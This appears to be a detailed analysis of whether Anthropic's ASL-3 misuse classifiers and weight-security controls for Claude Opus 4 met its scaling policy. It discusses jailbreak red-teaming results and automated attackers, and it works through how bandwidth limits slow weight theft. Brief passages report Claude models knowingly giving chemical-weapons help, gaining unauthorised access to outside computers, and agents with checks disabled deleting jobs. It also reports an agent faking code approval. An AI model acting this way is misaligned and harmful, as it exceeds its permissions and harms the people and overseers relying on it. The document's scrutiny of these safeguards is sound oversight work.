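Splitting the attacks by date made the test fair in one respect, because Anthropic could not train on attacks that came later. But both halves came from the same group of people attacking the same system, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. If an attack exposes a basic flaw in the design, Anthropic expects the repair to take weeks or months.

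### Biological coverage for a threshold with four weapon types

Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that, at launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four types in the CBRN-3 threshold. The company was still considering whether to extend them to others. To stop someone who wanted help with a chemical weapon, Anthropic therefore relied on older defences, mainly Opus 4's training to refuse.

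That training seems to be a weak barrier against jailbreaks, given the 14% block rate for an unguarded model. Opus 4 may have been better than that model, but later Claude models still had lapses. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer.

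Whether the narrow coverage met the standard depends on what "the capability in question" means. If it means the danger Anthropic had found, biological coverage was enough, because the worrying results for Opus 4 came from biology. But the policy treats CBRN-3 as a single capability, and Anthropic's promise about models it could not clear makes no exception for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

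To justify the exception, Anthropic could have shown that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Safeguards Report instead argues that threats outside its focus are less likely, and accepts that protection against them is lower. Putting biological weapons first may be sensible, since they can spread by themselves. The launch safeguards were ready for biological misuse, but Anthropic has not publicly shown that they were ready for the rest of the threshold.

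### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

No safeguard stops every attack, so Anthropic had to decide how much resistance counts as robust. It took the term to require identifying the most obvious and likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and then placing "significant obstacles" in their path.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for this reading. First, nobody has solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks, so a numerical target would have had little evidence to support it. Second, when the company made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic says the purpose of the standard was to end that situation.

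Anthropic considered and rejected stricter readings of the policy, including one that would require it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and another that would require its safeguards to be 100% effective. It points out that the policy also calls for monitoring and quick repairs, which would be pointless if the safeguards could never fail. It adds that very costly measures against remote dangers would not fit the policy's description of its approach as proportional.

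These objections are convincing, but only against two extreme readings. The red-teaming criterion suggests a reading in between, because it requires that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, which is stricter than requiring significant obstacles. Four people beat an earlier and larger system in little more than a week of full-time work each, while the attacker in the CBRN-3 threshold has up to a year.

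Those four were exceptional, though, and most people with an undergraduate science degree could not do the same. A novice would more likely copy someone else's published jailbreak. So on the middle reading too, the practical question is how often a good jailbreak is available to anyone who looks for one, which is what Anthropic chose to concentrate on.

Anthropic published its interpretation of the standard in the same document in which it declared the standard met. By then it knew what its classifiers could do, so meeting that interpretation is weaker evidence of readiness than meeting one set beforehand would have been.

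### A jailbreak on one day in five to ten

Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". That allows for about 36 to 73 days a year, which is more than a reader might expect from a robust system.

The estimate looks more acceptable under Anthropic's account of how an attack would go. A novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, with follow-up questions whenever something went wrong in the laboratory. If Anthropic blocked each jailbreak within a few days, the attacker would repeatedly have to find a new one. Jailbreaks would also make some answers worse.

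The same total could be much more dangerous if the days were consecutive. A single breach lasting 73 days would be long enough for a whole project on Anthropic's own timescale. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if repairs usually take days, as they did in the retraining test, and basic flaws that take months to fix are rare.

An attacker might not need help for that long. Someone could get a detailed plan from the model in a few days and carry it out later without further help. Anthropic considers this less likely but says it cannot be confident of that, and it left such short interactions out of its main analysis.

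Anthropic shows no calculation behind the figure, so it is best read as an informed guess. It is also not a limit, since Anthropic promised only to consider costly remedies if jailbreaks turned out to be available far more often. Still, publishing it gave outsiders something to compare with later experience.

### Later classifiers

The first detailed evidence on newer systems came eight months after the launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs that Anthropic had put through human red-teaming. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the normal detail.

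| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Answered all eight | Computing cost, relative | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The previous generation of classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and closely resembles the setup in Anthropic's bounty just before the launch. Testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to every question, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. That is about half the average in the earlier public challenge. The two tests used different questions and counted hours differently, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's warning that its production classifiers might be easier to beat than the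 ones in its large tests.

The improvements came from design changes. A single classifier now reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. To save money, the production version first runs a probe, a very small calculation on internal signals that the guarded model produces anyway. Only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious goes on to a full classifier. Anthropic ran this version on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

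The savings are large and well supported. The gain in robustness is less certain because the production version faced far fewer attempts. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious jailbreaks and only one that answered all eight questions. Testers found one serious jailbreak and none that answered all eight, which is encouraging, but a difference of that size could be luck.

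There is little independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but they don't report these groups' results separately. They say that expert testers outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

Automation has since become a bigger threat to the classifiers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals, Anthropic (2026) describes an automated attacker that it built for its own testing. Anthropic tested it on three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons, with eight questions for each. In all 24 cases, the attacker equalled or beat the best human entry from that year's bounties. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or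 months. This helps Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, but hours of skilled human work, the main measure of difficulty in 2025, no longer indicate how difficult an attack is for someone with a similar tool.

Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities whatever its competitors do, as GovAI notes. In the Roadmap, the company pledges safeguards at least as robust as the original classifiers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. The safeguards could meet that pledge and still become easier to bypass if attackers improve faster than the classifiers do.

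### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

Anthropic had promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covered the same measures nine months after the launch and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August the company had to correct that rating to "low".

The reason was a gap that had existed since the first ASL-3 launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details from Anthropic's second risk report. The company pays outside workers to chat with its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms these workers used. About 50,000 people had access, and most could ask whatever they liked. They produced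 some 133 million exchanges.

A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no monitoring system could detect the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have been hired.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from authorised red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice, partly because most conversations were short. This is believable because the review covered the whole period, but the review relied on one model to select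 the conversations for staff to read.

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about a smaller lapse on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key through a software flaw. For about two weeks, they had access to models including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

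As in the 2025 test, the fault was in the software around the classifiers, not in the classifiers themselves. In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic had said it would treat a classifier outage as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak, and that it expected such events to be rare. This one lasted eleven months, though only for a limited group and not for the general public. Anthropic had also promised to check regularly that the safeguards worked consistently across its products, but it had left the feedback platforms out of its risk assessment.

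The gap also affects whether the safeguards count as ready on launch day. The platforms were not open to the public, so the red-teaming criterion, which concerns "generally accessible systems", arguably did not apply to them. The criterion for trusted users is harder to set aside, because tens of thousands of people had access to a model with weaker safeguards and Anthropic had vetted none of them itself. On 22 May 2025 the biological classifiers were working for ordinary customers, but not everywhere that people outside the company could use the model. Anthropic did not know this at the time, and it now thinks other undiscovered gaps of the same kind are more likely.

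## Checking the protection of the model weights

The Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This is harder for outsiders to judge than the safeguards against misuse, which anyone with an account can test by trying to jailbreak Claude. Outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to try to steal the weights, so the public evidence is mostly what the company chose to disclose.

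### The attackers and the criteria

Anthropic had to protect the weights against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, hacktivists and its own employees, though a late amendment excluded staff with access to the systems that process the weights. The standard covered state-sponsored hackers only if they used broad methods that did not single out Anthropic. It also left out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on zero-day flaws (software flaws the maker does not yet know about).

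Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This reasoning is convincing for a government that already has weapons experts and wants the model for its own programme, but less so for one that steals the weights and then sells, leaks or loses them, because the model could reach the novices whom ASL-3 is meant to stop.

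The standard had four criteria. Anthropic had to map the threats to the weights, adopt controls in line with established security frameworks, plan audits, and document how partners' platforms would meet the same requirements. The criterion on controls covered access to the weights, the software and hardware that developers used, monitoring for intruders, and staffing. It mostly listed what Anthropic expected to need, so the company could choose other measures.

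The audit criterion required Anthropic only to develop plans for auditing its security and for sharing the findings with management. It did not require Anthropic to complete an audit before launching a model, or to show the results to anyone outside the company.

### Four measures against four kinds of attack

In the activation report, Anthropic divides a theft of the weights into three stages. The attacker first gets in by compromising a staff laptop, a supplier's software, an office or a cloud server, then gains wider access, and finally copies the weights out. The company singles out four of its new controls, which together address all three stages.

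Allowlisting protects staff devices by letting them run only programs that Anthropic has approved, so malware in an infected attachment should fail to start. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware". That is a modest claim, given that the standard covers organised criminals and corporate spies, and that Anthropic said in the announcement that its controls were aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors". An attacker can also get around allowlisting by stealing a password or misusing an approved program, so the later layers have to work too.

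Change management protects against someone slipping a harmful change into the software that Anthropic's systems run. For code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on each change, and it makes specific teams responsible for critical parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes.

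Two-party authorisation, which Anthropic had already described in July 2023, protects access to the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account therefore still lacks the approval. The control depends on the second person actually examining the request, and on nobody being able to reach the weights without going through the approval system.

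Egress bandwidth controls address the final stage, copying the weights out. Anthropic considers the other three measures established good practice but calls this one more unusual and experimental.

### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

A bandwidth limit increases the time needed to copy a file, which is the file's size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Anthropic later described its weights as "multi-terabyte" but has not published their exact size or its bandwidth limits. The table assumes weights of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and compares them with a 20-megabyte research document. All the figures are illustrative.

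| Total outgoing rate | Time to copy the weights | Time to copy the document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Limiting outbound transfers to 10 megabits per second would give the security team more than two weeks to notice that someone was copying the weights. At the fastest rate, the copying could finish before anyone had read the first alert. The limit does almost nothing to protect a document that describes how Anthropic trains its models, because such a small file transfers quickly even when the rate is limited.

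The delay helps only if someone notices the copying. If the system normally sends out a gigabit per second, a theft at 10 megabits per second would add just 1% to the traffic. An attacker could also shrink the weights first by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the 18.5 days to under five but make the model somewhat worse. The limit has to apply to every route out of the system, because a single exempt connection at 10 gigabits per second would cut the time to 27 minutes.

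Anthropic says the work also forced it to understand and control how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This suggests that Anthropic understood those data flows less completely before.

### How finished the work was at launch

On launch day, Anthropic called its egress bandwidth controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, so they were not yet that low. Anthropic could still have met the Security Standard with its other controls, because the standard never mentions bandwidth limits.

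The exceptions to Anthropic's security controls are a bigger concern. Among its next steps, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", along with better tracking of whether staff resolved them on time. Any large organisation has exceptions, such as an old system that can't run new security software. But attackers look for these gaps, and Anthropic did not disclose how many there were or whether any could be used to reach the weights.

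In the standard, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and security-adjacent roles. It reported 5.2%, just within that range, and considered the commitment fulfilled. Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent", so a slightly narrower definition could have put the figure below the range. The figure also reflects how much effort Anthropic put into security rather than how well the model weights were protected.

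Before the launch, Anthropic had outside auditors review its initial design for the ASL-3 controls, and they suggested important improvements. But a design review can't establish that the controls work in daily use. Under the policy, Anthropic was expected to have a separate audit that tested a sample of the controls in operation. It promised further outside reviews but did not report completing this audit.

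In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 groups of security measures that it intended to use for ASL-3. The activation report describes counterparts to most of them, but it does not mention the planned insider threat programme or the sweeps of offices for surveillance devices. Anthropic left some controls out of the report, so both may have been in place anyway.

In the activation report, Anthropic states that it believes its deployment measures make it robust to persistent misuse, but it makes no equivalent statement that its security measures make it highly protected against theft. It treats the Security Standard as implemented and calls this "a good first step". On this evidence, Anthropic had a substantial security programme in place at launch, with gaps it knew about. Outsiders cannot check whether the programme was strong enough to meet the standard.

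### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anthropic holds several general certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests a company's controls over a period of time, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These certifications are the best independent evidence available, but many companies with no model weights to protect also hold them.

| Claim | Public evidence | What rests on Anthropic's word |
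|---|---|---|
| Anthropic meets general security standards | Certifications that required outside audits | How far the audits covered the systems that hold the weights |
| It added more than 100 controls | Brief descriptions of some of them | The full list, and how completely each is in use |
| Egress limits slow a theft | An explanation of the method | The limits, the exempt routes and the speed of response |
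| 5.2% of staff work on security | The figure itself | Which roles count |
| Auditors reviewed the design | A statement that they suggested improvements | Who they were, what they found and what Anthropic fixed |
| Partners protect the weights equally well | A list of controls that partners must have | Whether the partners have them |

Even the number of new controls is uncertain. In the activation report, Anthropic refers to more than 100 *new* controls, but in the announcement it refers to more than 100 *different* controls, which could include older ones.

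The public evidence on misuse safeguards is much more detailed than the evidence on the security of the model weights. The Safeguards Report gives test results and describes weaknesses that testers found, so readers have enough information to dispute its conclusions. Anthropic also simulated attacks to test its security but published no results. The activation report refers readers to the Safeguards Report for a fuller argument about deployment but names no such document for security, and there appears to be no public security assessment of similar detail.

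An internal report on the security safeguards should exist, because version 2.2 of the policy required a separate report for each required safeguard. In the policy, Anthropic promised the public only summaries without sensitive details, and the security half of the activation report arguably fulfils that promise.

Anthropic has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of exceptions would help thieves. But it could have named its auditors, or disclosed whether the people it hired to attack its systems ever reached the weights and, if so, whether it then closed the route they used. Readers would have learned more from that than from the number of controls.

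### The security evidence from 2026

Anthropic described its security again in the February Risk Report, listing ten notable controls, including bandwidth limits, two-party approval and allowlisting. Another requires staff with privileged cloud access to log in again every hour. A further control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if an attacker has stolen valid credentials.

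Anthropic no longer called the egress controls preliminary, but it claimed only that they made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". That falls short of its 2025 goal of making undetected theft very difficult. It also said that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would require more investment in security than it had made so far.

In its second Risk Report, in August, Anthropic again listed ten main controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reads the report from a security perspective. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted what the caveats were and which controls they applied to.

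Anthropic also expected theft to become harder to prevent. Attackers get more places to try as the company adds computing capacity from more providers, some with weaker security than others. Anthropic expected the models' abilities to improve faster than defences, and stricter checks on customers to make stealing the weights more attractive to anyone who wants to use a model without safeguards.

The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap shows more clearly what remained unfinished. Its security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key improvements by July 2027, because security depends on the weakest link and Anthropic has to get many small things right. This fits Holden Karnofsky's view that attention to the weights had crowded out general security. In October 2026, the company added the physical security of datacentres to the goal. It also wants comprehensive central records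 of its critical AI development work by January 2027, partly to detect theft. These goals go beyond ASL-3, so they don't show that Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, only that it thought large parts of its defences needed strengthening more than a year after the activation.

The Roadmap also casts doubt on the isolated network that the 2025 policy suggested as a fallback if the Security Standard was not ready. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed and revised Roadmap goals, includes a May 2026 update in which the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

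Storing an unused model in isolation is much easier than serving customers from an isolated network, and Anthropic wanted to sell Opus 4. If its security had not been ready in May 2025, the suggested fallback would probably not have allowed a normal launch. This gave the company a stronger reason to meet the standard.

### Outside reviews

Outsiders examined several of Anthropic's safety claims in 2026, but none of the known reviews was an audit of its defences against weight theft. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The report had a section on weight security, and METR received an unredacted version, so it may have seen details that the public has not. However, the review was about the model's behaviour. In a second review, METR (2026) assessed the part of the February Risk Report on automated research.

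A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system, according to the blog post on the August report. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time of the report. This is the closest thing to a published outside test of security. It is relevant to theft by an insider or a misbehaving AI agent, but did not test whether an outside attacker could reach the weights.

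Two other mechanisms could produce more evidence. Version 2.2 of the policy called for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, so a favourable result would not show that the weights were safe. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of the Risk Reports. The Next Web noted after the August report that the Trust had not requested one.

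### Incidents and their relevance to theft

Anthropic disclosed several serious incidents in 2026, but most of them provide little evidence about whether someone could steal the weights. The contractors who obtained an access key in April could send requests to models that stayed on Anthropic's systems, but they did not reach the weights. The eleven months without classifiers on the feedback platforms were a failure of the misuse safeguards.

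Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers at other organisations because someone had misconfigured an outside test environment. These cases raise questions about how safely developers test their models, but nobody took Claude's weights.

A more relevant case is an internal accident in which, according to the blog post, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee's AI use or these agents, so the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Theft of the weights would give no such warning, because a thief who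 copies them leaves the originals in place. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still did not cover all activity on sensitive clusters. The lack of any reported theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

Someone could also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic introduced defences against distillation for its newer models, but described them as not yet highly robust. The Security Standard does not cover distillation, so a successful case would not show that the standard had failed, although it could give an attacker some of the benefits of stealing the weights.

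The main effect of better AI hacking may be to make the standard harder to meet. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models with their cyber safeguards removed and deliberately gave them internet access. One agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval of the change. Anthropic requires extra code reviews because of attacks like this. The 2025 standard excluded only about ten non-state groups from the attackers it covered, because so few could build attacks on unknown flaws. If AI tools give ordinary criminals that ability, Anthropic will have to stop much stronger attacks to remain protected against "most" attackers, and controls that were good enough in May 2025 may no longer meet the same standard.

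## Checking whether the requirement changed before launch

Anthropic could have become ready for ASL-3 by improving its safeguards or by easing the requirement, and the launch would have looked the same from outside. If Anthropic met the requirement as first written, the policy may have led it to make the necessary improvements. If Anthropic eased the requirement first, its safeguards fell short of the original standard, and the case that the policy forced it to improve them is weaker.

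The timing of a change matters as well as its direction. Nobody had built ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, so correcting the policy's first draft a year later is not suspicious in itself. A change is much more suspicious if it was made days before a launch and affected a requirement on which work was unfinished.

### The ASL-3 wording from 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0, Anthropic mostly listed measures it would take. In version 2.0 (October 2024), which it presented as the result of lessons from the policy's first year, it described what the safeguards had to achieve and left itself free to choose the measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) revised the capability thresholds but neither ASL-3 standard, and version 2.2 changed only a footnote to the Security Standard.

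The Deployment Standard therefore changed once before the launch.

| Point | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Strong measures to prevent misuse | Robustness to persistent attempts at misuse | Clarified |
| Result of red-teaming | No risk of catastrophe found | Realistic attackers highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Loosened |
| What has to pass red-teaming | Every way of using the model, such as fine-tuning | Systems open to general users; access controls and monitoring for staff and trusted users | Loosened |
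| Response to jailbreaks | Maximum response times | Repairs fast enough that attackers do not become meaningfully more dangerous | Fixed limit dropped, but Anthropic must show the result |
| Proof | No Safeguards Report | A Safeguards Report that argues the case, with internal criticism | Tightened |

The most important change was to the red-teaming requirement. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until "thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". No test could show that this standard had been met if it is read literally, and every complete jailbreak would count against meeting it. Under the later wording, safeguards can pass despite occasional jailbreaks, as long as attackers cannot get dangerous help consistently. Four people had beaten an earlier set of classifiers on every question, so Anthropic's case for its safeguards depended partly on the looser wording.

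Anthropic made this change seven months before the launch and left the standard alone afterwards, so it did not ease the requirement for the misuse safeguards shortly before launch. It published its plan for the classifiers on the same day as the change, so when it settled the wording it already knew their general design, but not yet how well the finished classifiers would perform.

Anthropic changed the Security Standard twice.

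| Point | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers | Unlikely to be able to steal the weights | High protection against most; about ten groups with state-level resources excluded | Unchanged |
| States | Unable to steal the weights without significant expense | Covered only if they use broad methods that do not target Anthropic | Unchanged |
| Employees | No exception in the summary of the standard | Most insider risk covered | Only insiders without access to systems that process the weights |
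| Secrecy of training methods | Internal compartmentalisation required | Part of a non-binding plan | Unchanged |

The October 2024 changes to the list of attackers loosened the requirement to protect against states, though Anthropic described them as a clarification. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to make theft expensive even for a government, while version 2.0 excluded any government that specifically targeted the company.

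In version 2.0, Anthropic also removed protection against distillation from the ASL-2 Security Standard because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Under version 1.0, ASL-3 had required this protection too, because each level included the measures of the level below. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but did not add the protection to ASL-3.

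### Earlier rules that Anthropic eased after missing them

Some of the October 2024 changes concerned rules that Anthropic had just failed to follow. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls, all in testing:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The new policy allowed six months.
- It had replaced the placeholder tests for autonomous abilities without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. The new text removed the ambiguity.
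- It had left basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as taking the best of several answers, out of some tests. It began tracking these gaps.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale. The new policy dropped the fixed margin.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in all four cases. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them.

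Some of these changes had good reasons. A three-month limit had pushed teams to test frequently when they could have been improving their methods, and nobody could measure the safety margin reliably. Still, the changes show that Anthropic sometimes responds to failing to meet a rule by relaxing it. When it changed the rules in October 2024, it admitted the shortfalls, which let readers judge whether the new rules were better or only easier to meet.

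### The amendment of 14 May

The main text of the Security Standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, and version 2.2 kept those words. But Anthropic rewrote footnote 11, which limits that coverage.

| | Footnote before 14 May 2025 | Footnote from 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must control | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
| Who is excluded | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
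| Basic insider | Not defined | Someone with neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights |
| Sophisticated insider | Not defined | Someone with standing access to those systems, or who can request temporary access |
| Later improvements | Part of the preparations for ASL-4 | Part of the preparations for higher security levels |

A state-compromised insider is an employee whom a government has recruited, bribed or coerced. The old wording excluded such a person from the standard only if they were also highly sophisticated. It did not explicitly exclude an engineer who stole the weights for money with no government involved.

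The new definitions classify insiders by access, not skill. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour on the relevant system counts as a sophisticated insider, while a security expert who can't request access counts as a basic one. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who has no access today but may request it tomorrow fits both. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders presumably takes priority, since otherwise the wording about requesting access would have little effect.

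The size of the change depends on how many people have or can request access. Every computer that trains or runs Claude has to load the weights, so "systems that process model weights" could be read broadly to include the machines that serve customers. Many researchers and engineers might need to work on these machines. Anthropic did not explain the phrase or say how many employees it covered.

On its policy page, Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision". It disclosed the amendment by publishing a marked-up copy and explaining the change in the policy's change log. But the amendment changed who counted as an attacker, and it came 44 days after the previous version and eight days before the launch of the first model that needed the standard.

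### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justified the amendment separately for each of the two capabilities that require ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much.

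This argument is partly convincing. Someone planning an attack could copy a published jailbreak in minutes, while an employee would need a rare combination of access and motive to steal the weights. But a single thief could publish the weights and give any number of people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome that worries Anthropic. And if theft hardly mattered for CBRN-3, it would be unclear why the policy required ASL-3 security for this threshold.

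The other capability, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic argued that the main danger from this capability is an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights. This argument leaves out the possibility that a less careful developer steals such a model and uses it to speed up its own research. Opus 4 had not reached this threshold, so the omission mattered more for later models than for the launch.

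The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection and this posed a serious danger to the world. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic made no such claim about competitors when it explained the May amendment. It argued that the stricter protection was unnecessary, so whether the amendment was justified depends on that argument.

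### Greenblatt's argument that Anthropic may have broken its policy

On 23 May, the day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt publicly questioned whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy. He welcomed the ASL-3 protections but objected to a company weakening a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

He starts from the rule that the weights needed ASL-3 security from the day Anthropic found it could not rule out that need, under the wording that applied that day.

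Greenblatt then argues that the amendment may have weakened the requirement for many employees. He guesses that the new exclusion covers anyone who can work with the weights without going through a restricted interface that the company has good reason to trust. That could be a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic's reference to a small number of employees capable of theft is consistent with this, because many people may have access even if few could get the files past the remaining controls. Without figures from Anthropic, outsiders cannot tell how much the requirement weakened.

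Criminal groups often break into a company by taking over an employee's account and using that person's access. If Anthropic's defences cannot stop an employee with access, Greenblatt doubts they can stop a criminal group that controls the same employee's computer.

The connection is real but weaker than he suggests. The standard still covered organised cybercrime, so Anthropic still had to defend against a hijacked account. Some controls also work better against a hijacker than against a dishonest employee. A hijacker may lack the physical security key and has to invent a reason for access that a colleague will believe, while the employee has the key and knows which reasons sound normal. But once a colleague has approved the access, an attacker inside the employee's session can do much of what the employee could.

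Greenblatt infers from the timing that Anthropic's security met the new requirement but not the old one, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to change the requirement. This inference is reasonable because Anthropic had already forecast by the end of March 2025 that its next model would probably need ASL-3, yet version 2.1 did not change the footnote. Anthropic changed it in the following six weeks, and a mismatch between the footnote's wording and the finished security work would explain why.

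If Anthropic found before 14 May that it could not rule out ASL-3, and its security did not meet the old wording at that point, it was out of compliance until the amendment took effect. Greenblatt calls the late change "quite suggestive" of this but does not claim to have proved it. He does not think a short period of weaker security around Opus 4 would have been a serious danger. His larger complaint is that outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account to know whether it kept its commitments.

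He adds that employees can judge security most easily by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. Once the standard no longer covers people like them, a worrying answer does not show that the company has failed to meet it, so they have less basis for a complaint.

### Innocent explanations

Greenblatt lists three ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

- Anthropic may have met the old bar with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.
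- A late security assessment, which the standard did not require, may have shown that the defences were inadequate. Anthropic could then have relied on temporary measures until it changed the footnote.
- The company may have made its formal decision about Opus 4 after 14 May, when the new wording already applied.

The policy allowed temporary measures if they gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3, so Anthropic would not have breached it under either of the first two explanations. But in both cases the permanent defences fell short of the old requirement, and Anthropic changed the requirement instead of permanently closing the gap. Neither explanation would therefore support the claim that the policy forced Anthropic to have the required safeguards ready in time.

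Greenblatt considers a decision after 14 May possible but hopes this isn't the explanation, because only eight days would then separate the decision from the release. He thinks it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until after it eased the requirement. A late decision could also have a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic had already chosen to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed, so it had little need for an early formal finding. In that case, it complied with the policy's wording but still eased the requirement while expecting to need it.

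Anthropic's published reasons for the amendment concern whether the old requirement was necessary, not whether the company had met it. As of May 2026, its policy page listed no shortfall in ASL-3 security, although Anthropic had admitted the four testing shortfalls on the same page in 2024. That counts slightly in the company's favour. But an internal reviewer who accepted a lenient reading of the old footnote would have found no shortfall to report.

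Greenblatt expects Anthropic's leaders to do what they think best, either by using flexibility in the policy's wording or by editing the wording in ways they can defend. He does not expect the company to violate the policy clearly and deliberately. The May amendment is more consistent with his expectation than with a company ignoring its rules.

### Two readings of the security goal

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky said that Anthropic staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. He had joined the company full time in January 2025, with the policy as his main focus, and advised the Responsible Scaling Officer.

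Some believed that even a skilled technical employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them. Karnofsky thinks this was unrealistic in the time Anthropic turned out to have. To stop a determined employee, a company might need to have a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code and commands that anyone runs on the weights, or to cut its offices and datacentres off from the internet. Either would slow research considerably.

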